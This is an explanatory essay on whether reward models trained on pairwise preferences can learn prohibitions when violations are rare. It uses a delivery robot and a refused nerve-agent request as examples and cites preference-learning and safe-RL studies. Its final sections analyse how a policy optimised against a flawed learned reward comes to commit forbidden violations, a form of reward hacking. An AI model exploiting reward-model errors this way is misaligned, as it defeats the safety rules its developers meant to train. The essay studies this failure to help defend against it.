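# Inferring Prohibitions from Pairwise Preferences When Violations Are Rare

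## Preferences, penalties and prohibitions

Preference learning trains an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Developers use it where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Chatbot developers use the same approach and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

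Comparisons rank behaviours, but people also have prohibitions, which are rules about what a machine must never do, however well it does everything else. If the behaviours people compare almost never break a prohibition, it is far from obvious that a machine can learn it from the comparisons.

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels around a housing estate and must never enter the children's play area in the middle, but nobody has programmed this rule into it. Its operator has a log of 10,000 runs, and in 10 of them the robot cut across the play area to save time. The operator can ask human judges to watch recordings of two runs and say which was better. Each run is a trajectory, meaning one complete behaviour that a judge sees. A run that enters the play area is a violation, so the log's violation rate is 0.001.

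For a language model, a trajectory is a response to a prompt. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 asks how to make a nerve agent. The model must refuse, and a response that contains the instructions is a violation. Unlike the robot, which seldom takes the shortcut, the model has few violations because few users ask for the instructions. Even a model that always complied would have a violation rate of only 1 in 1,000.

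### From comparisons to behaviour

The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs in a loop. A policy, the network that chooses the agent's actions, produces trajectories. The system shows a person pairs of short clips from these trajectories, and for each pair the person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or declines to compare them. Another network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, then adjusts the policy so that its behaviour scores higher under the reward model. The new behaviour supplies new clips. People gave only pairwise comparisons, with no numerical ratings and no labels marking a clip as safe or unsafe.

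Ordinary skills needed little of this feedback. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks the team tried, and about an hour was enough for new tricks such as a backflip. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Judging so little is less of a problem for skills, which show up in clip after clip, than for a rule that matters in one run in a thousand.

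Judges see clips because people struggle to compare long recordings reliably, which is the reason *PAWS* (2026) gives for using short segments of fixed length. A rare event appears in a smaller share of clips than of whole runs. If the robot spends 20 seconds of a ten-minute run in the play area, only about one in thirty clips from that run shows it there. We will generously assume that the robot's judges watch whole runs.

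Some newer methods don't use a reward model. *SP3O* (2026) uses preferences between segments to estimate the difference in their rewards, and updates the policy from those estimates. It still learns from comparisons, so it misses whatever they don't reveal about a prohibition.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward model, developers need an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the total score of trajectory A, added up over its steps. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

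$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Put another way, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Training looks for scores that make the judges' actual answers probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a collection of comparisons is

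$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \big[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\big]$$

Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the judge chose A, the values are swapped if the judge chose B, and both are one half for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives 2 points to run A, a quick delivery, and 1 point to run B, a slower one. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the judge chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the judge chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount.

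Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1, because only the difference enters the formula. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies on the scale, so no score on it means "forbidden". Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards to an average of zero before training the policy.

The team also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make careless mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. The predicted probability of preferring the better clip therefore cannot exceed 0.95, however bad the behaviour in the other clip is.

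### Penalties, budgets and prohibitions

The simplest way to discourage a violation is to subtract a finite penalty from the score. Say the delivery robot loses one point for every minute it spends on a run and five points for entering the play area. If the shortcut through the play area saves one minute, the robot goes round. Then roadworks close the usual path, and the detour takes eight minutes longer than the shortcut. The shortcut now scores three points more than the detour, so a robot that maximises its score drives through the play area.

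OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, which introduced a set of test environments for safe learning, has a similar example with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, found the same problem in a driving simulation. They wrote rules such as staying clear of other cars either as a penalty or as a constraint, a condition that any acceptable controller has to meet. When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalised controller tried to get through them to keep its speed, while the constrained one stopped. When the goal changed to pulling over, the old penalty was too strong and the car failed to pull over. Unlike the constraint, the penalty needed retuning for each situation. This is decent evidence for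 writing rules as constraints. It is not evidence about comparisons, because the learning algorithm received noisy readings of the constraint itself, which in the driving task were reduced to yes-or-no answers about whether a controller was acceptable.

A penalty also makes it easy to relax a requirement without admitting it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. Their example is a language model that is supposed to give no unsafe responses but ends up giving a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness, a trade-off that nobody wrote down. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences. It is worse for a robot to arrive a minute late than on time, and a trade-off is the right way to treat that difference.

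A budget sets how much violation is acceptable on average, and the size of the penalty follows from it. In OpenAI's example, the developer picks an acceptable collision rate at the start, and training raises the penalty until the car meets it. A budget suits problems like scuffed paintwork or late parcels, but it seems wrong for the play area, where the operator doesn't have an acceptable number of entries in mind.

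A prohibition excludes a behaviour whatever else would be gained. Philosophers often call such a rule a side constraint, a term that goes back to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick contrasted side constraints with the aim of minimising total rights violations. Humanities LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* explains that this aim could justify punishing someone known to be innocent to calm a mob. On Nozick's view, the innocent person's rights rule that out even if the mob goes on to do worse, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* notes that he left room for a possible exception to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

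If the gain from a run is capped, the operator can stop the robot from choosing to enter by setting the penalty above the cap. But the robot may still accept a small risk of entering by accident. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points, and driving close to the open gate saves one minute, worth one point, at some risk of skidding in. Driving close raises the expected score whenever that risk is below 1 in 1,000. Over enough runs, a robot that does this will eventually skid in among the children.

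### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers have a standard way to write down a task together with a safety requirement. It starts from the Markov decision process, which describes an agent acting step by step. At each step t the agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t. It receives a reward r(s_t, a_t) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s_t, a_t) for unsafe steps and a limit d on the expected total cost. The best policy π is the one that solves

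$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where the expectation is an average over the runs that the policy produces. (Many versions also give later steps less weight.) Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the definition from Altman's work of 1999 and describe this expected-cost version as one of the most popular. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for research on safe exploration.

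For the delivery robot, let the cost be 1 each time it enters the play area and 0 otherwise. If it entered once in each of the 10 offending runs, the average cost per run in the log is 0.001, so its present behaviour is acceptable when d = 0.001. A policy under which the robot entered ten times in one run out of every 10,000 would be equally acceptable, since the average is the same. Any positive d allows the robot to enter the play area some of the time.

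Setting d = 0 turns the requirement into a prohibition, provided costs can't be negative. A clean run then can't make up for a bad one, so the average is zero only if the total cost is zero with probability one. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes, for costs of 0 and 1, that a run's total cost is zero exactly when no state in it breaks the requirement. If costs could be negative, and the robot received a cost of −1 for helping someone across the road, that could cancel the cost of an entry.

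*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) limits the units of damage in each run instead of the average across runs, requiring that, with probability one, no run exceeds a fixed allowance. An allowance of 1 would guarantee that the robot never entered the play area twice in a run, but would let it enter once in every run, which is unacceptable. With an allowance of zero, the limit on each run and the limit on the average are equivalent.

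A common way to solve the constrained problem is to use a penalty that changes during training. In the Lagrangian method, which Ramirez and colleagues use as their illustration, the penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. With d = 0 and non-negative costs, the policy can never be below the limit, so the penalty can only rise or stay the same. Ramirez and colleagues also show that sometimes no fixed penalty solves the constrained problem. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most some ε between 0 and 1. A penalty coefficient below 1 leads to a solution that ignores the limit, and one above 1 leads to x = 0, which gives up far more than the limit requires. This is a good argument against using fixed penalties to meet a budget, but a weaker one against using them to enforce a prohibition, because if ε is zero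 then x = 0 is the right answer, and any coefficient above 1 finds it. The remaining difficulty is knowing how large the penalty needs to be.

Setting d = 0 is also demanding. If every route out of the depot carries a tiny chance of a skid into the play area, the only policy that strictly satisfies the constraint is to stay in the depot. Specifying a constraint also doesn't guarantee that a policy will satisfy it during training or afterwards. Castellano and colleagues note that the usual methods for average-cost limits typically satisfy them only in the long run, with possibly unlimited violations along the way. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a policy may satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

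### Can comparisons supply the rule?

All of this assumes that somebody has written down the cost function c, which the robot's operator hasn't done. The operator could draw the play area on a map, and for a real play area that would be sensible. But nobody has an equivalent definition for most of what people want a language model to refuse or what passengers consider dangerous driving.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study the case where the learner knows neither the cost function nor the limit. They apply the Bradley–Terry model to costs, assuming that judges tend to prefer the trajectory with the lower cost. They point out that the model is built to learn which trajectory costs more and can be badly wrong about how much each one costs, which is what a limit depends on. They therefore supplement the comparisons by having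 people label individual trajectories as safe or unsafe.

The delivery robot's operator must try to teach it never to enter the play area using only comparisons of ordinary runs. When a judge prefers a clean run to one that crosses the play area, the choice shows that crossing is worse but gives little indication of how much worse, and very few pairs drawn from the log include a crossing. In nearly all the others, people compare two runs that stayed on the path, and they often choose the faster one. These choices can teach the robot to prefer speed, which favors the shortcut through the play area.

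## What a comparison can say about a prohibition

Suppose the delivery robot's operator has unlimited comparisons, and half of them are mixed pairs, in which exactly one of the two runs enters the play area. A reward model trained on these comparisons can learn to score every run that stays out above every run that enters. This ranking isn't yet a prohibition, because the comparisons don't determine which scores are forbidden or how large the penalty for a violation should be.

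### When all the judges agree

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, worked out a case in which comparisons do teach a safety rule. They consider a crowd of judges who want different things from a machine but object to the same unsafe actions. Each judge scores a trajectory by adding up a personal task reward over its L steps and subtracting K points for every unsafe step. K is the same for everyone. Let R be the largest task reward, positive or negative, that any judge gives to a single step. If

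$$K > 2LR$$

then every judge prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons ranks them the same way.

The first half follows from simple arithmetic. The worst possible safe trajectory scores −LR and the best possible unsafe one scores LR − K, so any safe trajectory outscores any unsafe one whenever K exceeds 2LR. If the robot's runs last ten minutes and each minute is worth at most one point either way, K must exceed 20 to guarantee this. The five-point penalty that failed when roadworks closed the usual path is well below that threshold.

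The second half depends on a result about Bradley–Terry training. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that a judge prefers an alternative to another one picked at random. If every judge prefers clean run A to violating run B, then A beats everything that B beats, so A has the higher Borda count.

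This proof assumes that training can give each trajectory whatever score fits best. Real reward models compute scores from features, using the same parameters for every trajectory, and this can make them reverse even unanimous judgements. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that Bradley–Terry training fails basic requirements like respecting unanimity when scores are linear in the features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended this result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with bounded parameters.

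Hollender and Kraiczy's simplest example needs only one judge. In delivery terms, each run has a speed value and a safety value, and the judge cares ten times as much about safety as about speed. Run A has speed 1 and safety 0, run B has 0 for both, and run C has speed −0.01 and safety 0.01. The judge prefers A to C and C to B. Training fits a linear score to these preferences, with two weights whose squares must add up to 1. Because A differs greatly from the other two in speed and hardly at all in safety, training puts nearly all the weight on speed and ranks B above C. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on the weights as a finite "budget", which large or frequent differences use up. Disagreement among several judges can restrict the weights in a similar way, even if no one imposes a limit.

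These cases are constructed, so they show that there is no guarantee, but not how often real reward models make the mistake. The problem has partial fixes. Hollender and Kraiczy recover the guarantee for linear scores, under suitable assumptions, if the compared pairs differ equally in every direction. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that goes against unanimous judgements less often than linear Bradley–Terry training does.

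### Carrying the rule over to a new task

A developer who has learned a safety rule from one set of comparisons will want to use it again. The obvious way is to add the learned reward to the reward for the new task, with some weight ω on the learned part and 1 − ω on the new one. Lin and Brown's second theorem explains what goes wrong. The learned reward also contains the judges' own goals, and if one group supplies a large enough share p of the comparisons, its ranking of all the trajectories becomes the learned ranking. A sufficient share is

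$$p > \frac{T-1}{N+T}$$

where T is the number of trajectories. To find N, take each pair that the groups disagree about, count the trajectories that the large group ranks strictly between the two, and keep the smallest count. With 100 trajectories and N = 50, a group with more than 66% of the comparisons takes over. If the groups disagree about two runs that are neighbours in the large group's ranking, N is zero and the theorem requires more than 99%.

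The learned reward keeps the prohibition because all the groups agree on it, but it also favors the other preferences of whichever group supplied most of the comparisons. For example, shopkeepers who want fast deliveries might supply nearly all the comparisons, and residents who want quiet ones the rest. If an operator then reuses the learned reward for quiet night-time deliveries, the robot will stay out of the prohibited play area but will hurry.

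Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their system infers a code for what a judge wants from a batch of that judge's comparisons, then trains a policy, called a skill, for each code. For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each step, and it learns only from the new task's reward. If every skill avoids unsafe steps, any sequence of skills avoids them too. This works for prohibitions but not for budgets. If the budget is one unit of cost per run, two skills could each stay within it by incurring their unit at different moments, but a policy that switched between them could incur two.

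The team tested this on six simulated control tasks, such as reaching a target without touching hazards or running in a given direction below a speed limit. Software generated the pairwise comparisons from known reward functions, and the data identified which comparisons came from the same simulated judge. In the averages below, a task reward of 1 matches an oracle with the true safety signal, and a violation score of 1 matches an agent that ignored safety.

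| Method | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Equal mix of task reward and learned reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Learned skills, using a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Learned skills, without a reward model | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The equal mix doesn't look terrible, but the results of mixing rewards depended heavily on ω. Averaged over all the weights the team tried, mixing gave a violation score of 0.35, or 0.45 when one simulated judge supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. The skills scored 0.04 or below in both cases.

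Lin and Brown also ran a toy language test with a single question about pets. The learner chose between two answers, and in half the test pairs one answer contained harmful text. An agent trained only on the task reward scored 0.95 and picked a harmful answer 24% of the time. The skill method scored 0.75 and never picked one. A harmless policy can't score much higher than 0.75, because the task reward does not depend on harm and is higher for the harmful answer in roughly half of the pairs that contain one.

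This is good evidence that comparisons can be used to transfer a shared safety rule to new tasks when violations are plentiful and the judges are consistent. Half of the data for the control tasks came from agents trained to ignore safety, and no human made any of the judgments. The skills did not prevent every violation. In the hazard-avoidance task, the two versions averaged about 0.4 and 0.2 violations per run, compared with 2.2 for the agent that ignored safety.

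### The missing zero point

Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so two operators with different prohibitions can have identical data. Suppose both operators' judges rank five runs in the same order, from best to worst: the main path, a short detour, a long detour, a route across the residents' lawn and a route through the play area. One operator forbids only the play area, and the other also forbids the lawn. Their judges give the same answer to every comparison, so a method that learns only from those answers has to produce the same robot for both.

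A big drop in the scores isn't a reliable sign of the boundary either. A run that delivers the parcel a day late would lose almost every comparison, even though lateness isn't forbidden.

The boundary matters most when all the options are bad. If roadworks close every route except the ones through the play area, the quickest way through still ranks first, whereas under a prohibition the robot should stay in the depot. The operator could add "stay in the depot" to the runs that judges compare, much as a language model's developer can include refusals. If judges always preferred staying put to entering the play area, that would settle this case. But comparing runs with doing nothing shows only which ones are worse than doing nothing, and not all of those are violations. For example, delivering a melted ice cream cake may be worse than not delivering it, but it isn't a violation.

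Lin and Brown's skills need no zero point because they copy the behaviour that judges like best, which is safe as long as a safe option exists. Lin and Brown also consider judges who share a cost function but tolerate different amounts of cost. The only prohibition these judges all agree on is the limit set by the most permissive judge. Safe/unsafe labels, like those Li and colleagues added to their comparisons, supply the boundary directly.

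### How large is the penalty?

Suppose judges see 20 mixed pairs and choose the clean run every time. If the clean run's score is higher by g in each pair, the Bradley–Terry probability of that result is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}\right)^{20}$$

The probability that the judges' answers would be unanimous is about 0.002 for a gap of 1, 0.38 for a gap of 3, 0.87 for a gap of 5 and 0.999 for a gap of 10. Their answers practically rule out a gap of 1, but are only 1.14 times as likely under a gap of 10 as under a gap of 5. Favouring 10 over 5 by 20 to 1 would take about 450 unanimous comparisons, and favouring 15 over 10 by the same margin would take about 66,000.

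Unlimited unanimous comparisons make this worse in one respect. Widening the gap always improves the fit a little, so no finite gap fits best. Siththaranjan and colleagues discourage extreme scores by adding (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores to the loss. Suppose there are only two runs, one clean and one violating, and judges always prefer the clean one. The fitted gap is about 3.9 with λ = 0.01 and about 7.8 with λ = 0.0001. The judges' answers are identical, but the developer has doubled the penalty for a violation by changing a setting that most people regard as a technical detail. Lin and Brown added a similar term when they mixed rewards, because the learned reward was often much larger in scale than the task reward.

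The Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference from inconsistency, so perfectly reliable judges leave the penalty undetermined. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap between the two options' scores is 1. If they always prefer A, the gap could be any large number. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a voting rule given only consistent choices can't distinguish a strong preference from an arbitrary choice between two equally valued options.

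### Judges who make mistakes

Real judges make mistakes, so the fitted penalty for a violation is finite, but its size depends on how often they make mistakes rather than on how serious the violation is. If they accidentally choose the violating run in 5% of pairs where only one run contains a violation, the odds in favour of the clean run are 19 to 1, and the fitted penalty approaches ln 19, or about 2.9. More data only makes that estimate more precise. The penalty would be the same whether a violation meant a scuffed gate or an injured child, as long as judges made mistakes equally often.

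A penalty of 2.9 is easy to outweigh. Suppose comparisons of clean runs put the main path 7 points above the detour. No single comparison has to show a gap that large. It can add up over seven steps, through six intermediate runs, with each run one point better than the last and preferred to it 73% of the time. The shortcut through the play area is as quick as the main path, and judges have compared it only with the main path. It therefore scores 2.9 points less than the main path and 4.1 more than the detour. When roadworks close the main path, a robot that maximises this score takes the shortcut.

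Developers can build the mistakes into the model, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time and are therefore wrong 5% of the time. Any sufficiently large gap then fits the clean run's 95% win rate, so the cap disappears and the penalty is undetermined again. The result is also sensitive to the assumed error rate. If judges choose the violation in 6% of mixed pairs, the fitted gap is about 4.5, but at 5% or less, no finite gap fits best.

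Lin and Brown tested their skill method with randomly flipped labels. Violations rose with the share of flipped labels while task performance hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only task performance could easily miss the increase in violations.

### Violations that judges prefer

Everything so far assumes that judges prefer the run without a violation, except by mistake. But a judge asked only which run was better may decide that saving fifteen minutes outweighs a brief drive through an empty play area, and deliberately choose the run with the violation. Similarly, a judge comparing a language model's responses to a dangerous question may prefer a detailed, well-written answer to a curt refusal. Lin and Brown's condition on K assumes there are no such judges.

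Siththaranjan and colleagues measured something close to this on a public dataset of human pairwise comparisons between chatbot responses. For half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. The team trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data. They then gave each model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

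The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the model trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. But the harmlessness model judged helpfulness correctly on ordinary prompts only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 68.2% for the combined model. Since the raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the experiment doesn't show how one person would weigh them together. It does show that a single score can lose a safety preference that is clear in half of its training data.

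To remedy this, they learn a range of possible scores for each response and rank responses by a value from the bottom of that range. A response that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other therefore scores badly. The better of two versions cut the combined model's failures to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. That failure rate is still far too high for a prohibition.

Disagreement between judges can hide a prohibition in the same way. Suppose nine judges in ten value the shortcut at one point, while the tenth, whose child plays there, values it at −1,000. The average is about −99. But comparisons record only which option each judge prefers, so the shortcut wins 90% of the time and gets a score 2.2 points higher than the clean run's. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with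 unlimited data. They add that giving extreme preferences more weight could be dangerous too, which is a fair concern because the extreme preference isn't always the one worth protecting.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

In the roadworks example, judges choose the main path over the shortcut 95% of the time, and they would choose the detour over the shortcut just as often. No set of scores reproduces all of these choices. If the main path is 7 points above the detour and 2.9 above the shortcut, the detour has to be 4.1 points below the shortcut, even though the judges would prefer the detour. A prohibition tends to cause this kind of conflict because a judge who applies one doesn't weigh the violation against the run's other merits.

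Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved what training finds in such cases. It finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the judges' actual ones, on average, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another.)

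The weights can decide whether the robot keeps out of the play area. Suppose the operator collects unlimited data, comparing the main path with the detour as often as with the shortcut. The best-fitting scores put the detour above the shortcut only if the data also include at least one direct comparison of the detour and the shortcut for about every 18 comparisons of each other kind. With a smaller share, the shortcut ranks higher despite being a violation, and collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help.

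Pukdee and colleagues checked their theorem on artificial data. As they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was true. When the model was false, the error fell from 10.2 to only 6.6 points, even though the scores were approaching the best available fit.

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the model is right. If the winning and losing responses to a given prompt come from independent sources, the correct score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A violation that never wins would score minus infinity, which is the unbounded penalty again. They warn that the condition can fail badly when someone makes one response by editing the other, and editing a clean response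 into a violating one is a natural way to produce mixed pairs.

Some preferences don't fit any ranking. A judge might prefer a run that clips the corner of the play area to a slower clean run because the entry is barely noticeable. For the same reason, the judge might prefer a run that cuts further in to the one that clips the corner. But when comparing the clean run with the one that cuts further in, the judge notices the violation and picks the clean run. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that no single score can capture a cycle like this. If the three preferences are equally strong and the dataset compares the pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three runs the same score.

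### Is a large finite penalty good enough?

In practice, a penalty may not need to be infinite, only larger than anything a violation could gain. Lin and Brown's experiments lend this some support. Violations were close to zero in most tasks with K set to 10, although their theorem would require more than 32 in the hazard-avoidance task and more than 128 in one of the running tasks. The theorem covers the worst case, and learners rarely meet trajectories that extreme. Lin and Brown also found that a larger K made exploration much worse.

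How well a finite penalty works depends on how hard training pushes towards high scores. Chatbot developers usually penalise a policy for drifting too far from the model they started with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution to this problem, in which the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by e^{βr}, up to a constant. Here r is the learned score, and a larger β means a stronger push. It follows that

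$$\text{odds of violating after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta(\text{gain} - \text{penalty})}$$

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to refuse or to give nerve-agent instructions, gains nothing from complying, and receives the penalty of 2.9 that error-prone judges produce. It still complies 5% of the time with β = 1, but only about once in 2.5 million attempts with β = 5, which is a strong point in favour of finite penalties.

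But suppose complying gains 7 points for helpfulness, and the model starts out complying about once in 1,000 attempts. Training with β = 1 raises that to more than 5%, and β = 2 raises it to about 77%. Raising β makes compliance rarer if the penalty is large enough and more common if it is too small, so the developer needs to know whether the penalty is large enough.

Lin and Brown prove a bound on the expected number of violations per run, but the proof treats K as a known part of the learned score, and comparisons don't reveal K. If a run strings together at most m skills, and each falls short of the best achievable score by at most δ, the bound is mδ/K. With five skills, a shortfall of 0.2 and K = 10, that is an average of at most one violation in ten runs.

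The reply seems right for the delivery robot, because the operator can set the penalty by hand above the most that a shortcut could save, as long as something can recognise an entry when it happens. It is much less convincing for a language model, where nobody knows the largest gain in score that a forbidden answer could bring. The developer also cannot attach a huge penalty to forbidden answers without a way to recognise them, which the comparisons were supposed to provide.

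## How scarcity limits what is learned

With unlimited mixed pairs, judges can at least teach the delivery robot that entering the play area is worse than staying out. The operator's log has very few such pairs, because only 1 run in 1,000 contains a violation.

### Counting mixed pairs

If a share p of all runs contain a violation, a pair drawn at random is mixed with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

since the violation can be in either run. At p = 0.001 this is 0.001998, so 10,000 random pairs contain about 20 mixed ones. Both runs contain a violation with probability p², which gives an expected 0.01 pairs out of 10,000. Judges will almost certainly never compare two violations, so the comparisons can't show whether clipping a corner of the play area is better or worse than driving through the sandpit. In the other 9,980 pairs, both runs are clean.

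The 20 mixed pairs overstate the evidence, because the log holds only ten violating runs. Each appears in two mixed pairs on average, and typically one or two never appear. If people watch both ten-minute runs at normal speed, judging 10,000 comparisons takes about 3,300 hours, or 167 hours for each mixed pair. Short clips would save time, but so few of them show a violation that 10,000 random pairs of clips would contain fewer than one mixed pair on average.

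There is also more than one way into a play area. Suppose the operator collects 10,000 pairs of new runs with the same violation rate and the following mix of violations.

| Way in | Share of violations | Expected mixed pairs | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through the north gate | 60% | 12 | below 0.001% |
| Shortcut through the south gate | 25% | 5 | 0.7% |
| Skidding in on ice | 10% | 2 | 14% |
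| Reversing in to let a car pass | 4% | 0.8 | 45% |
| Following a pedestrian in | 1% | 0.2 | 82% |

The chance that at least one of the five kinds never appears is about 91%. A prohibition on dangerous answers from a language model covers many more than five kinds. If there were 20 equally common kinds, 20 mixed pairs would leave about seven of them unseen. A neural network may well generalise from the gates to the skid, but the operator has no comparison to check whether it did.

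### What 20 mixed pairs can teach

*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) analyses a closely related problem, predicting whether a very rare event will occur. In its model, the log-odds of the event are a + bx, where x is a feature of the case, b is its effect and a sets the baseline rate. Wang let a fall as the dataset grew, so that events became a vanishing share of the data even though their number, n₁, kept rising. The error in the estimates then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, regardless of the size of the whole dataset.

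In Wang's simulations, the dataset grew from 1,000 cases to a million, while the average number of events grew only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error in b fell by a factor of nine, roughly in line with the eightfold increase in events. Wang also proved that discarding most of the non-events barely reduces precision, provided that the remaining non-events still far outnumber the events. Copying the events doesn't help, and adding a random number of copies of each, one on average, increases the variance of the estimates by 25%.

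This applies to safety labels, where the event is a violation. If someone labelled every run in the robot's log as safe or unsafe, the precision of the learned boundary would depend on the ten violations, and labelling another 10,000 safe runs would hardly improve it.

The result applies to comparisons only by analogy. Mixed pairs, in which only one run contains a violation, are rare, but both answers are common because the first run wins about as often as the second. Suppose a run's score is its task score, minus a penalty g if it contains a violation. Then g doesn't appear when both runs are clean, and it cancels when both contain violations. Only mixed pairs give direct evidence about g, so their number corresponds to n₁. Clean pairs help indirectly because they show how much judges value speed, which is needed to estimate g from a choice between a fast run with a violation and a slow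 clean one.

Near-unanimous judges reveal little about the size of a large penalty, and scarcity makes it costlier still to measure. If the model already knows everything else about the score, and the two runs in each of m mixed pairs are otherwise equally good, the standard error of g is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,q(1-q)}}$$

where q is the probability that judges choose the clean run. Getting the standard error down to 0.5 takes about 20 mixed pairs if g is 1, 89 if g is 3 and 600 if g is 5. At the robot's violation rate, that means about 10,000, 44,000 and 300,000 random pairs.

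Learning the direction of the preference is much easier. Indifferent judges would choose the clean run in all 20 mixed pairs only about once in a million times, so 20 unanimous answers leave little doubt that judges dislike something about the violating runs. It's less clear what they dislike. If the robot used the north gate in all ten recorded violations, "never drive through the north gate" explains the judges' choices as well as "never enter the play area". A robot that learned the first rule could still enter through the south gate.

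### Small average errors can be dangerous

A reward model that ranked the violating run higher in every mixed pair, and got every other pair right, would score 99.8% on a test set of random pairs, which most developers would consider excellent. But a policy trained against this reward model is optimised to produce behaviour the model scores highly, so the policy can learn to commit violations.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Ordinary outputs have a true score of 0, and the learned reward scores them correctly. Bad outputs have a true score of −1, but the learned reward gives them a positive score, γ. The starting policy produces a bad output with probability ε. If ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the mean squared error of the learned reward is only 0.004. Training multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^{βγ}, where β again measures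 how hard training pushes towards high scores. The trained policy produces bad outputs 13% of the time with β = 5 and 96% of the time with β = 10. Training on the true score with β = 10 would have reduced bad outputs to one in 22 million.

Their first theorem bounds the damage. Let h be the true reward, r the learned one and ρ the distribution of outputs that people labelled. Regret measures how much worse the trained policy is than one trained on h, counting both its true reward and its drift from the starting policy. The theorem gives

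$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2} \times C \times \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r)$$

The variance is roughly the error that a test on the labelled outputs would find. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between how often a trained policy produces an output and how often that output appears under ρ, taken over all outputs and all policies trained on r, on h or on a blend of the two. In the example with β = 10, labelling outputs from the starting policy gives a variance of 0.004 and a coverage factor of about 957. The resulting bound of 19 is loose, since the actual regret is 1.6, but the calculation shows how a tiny average error can coexist with a large loss.

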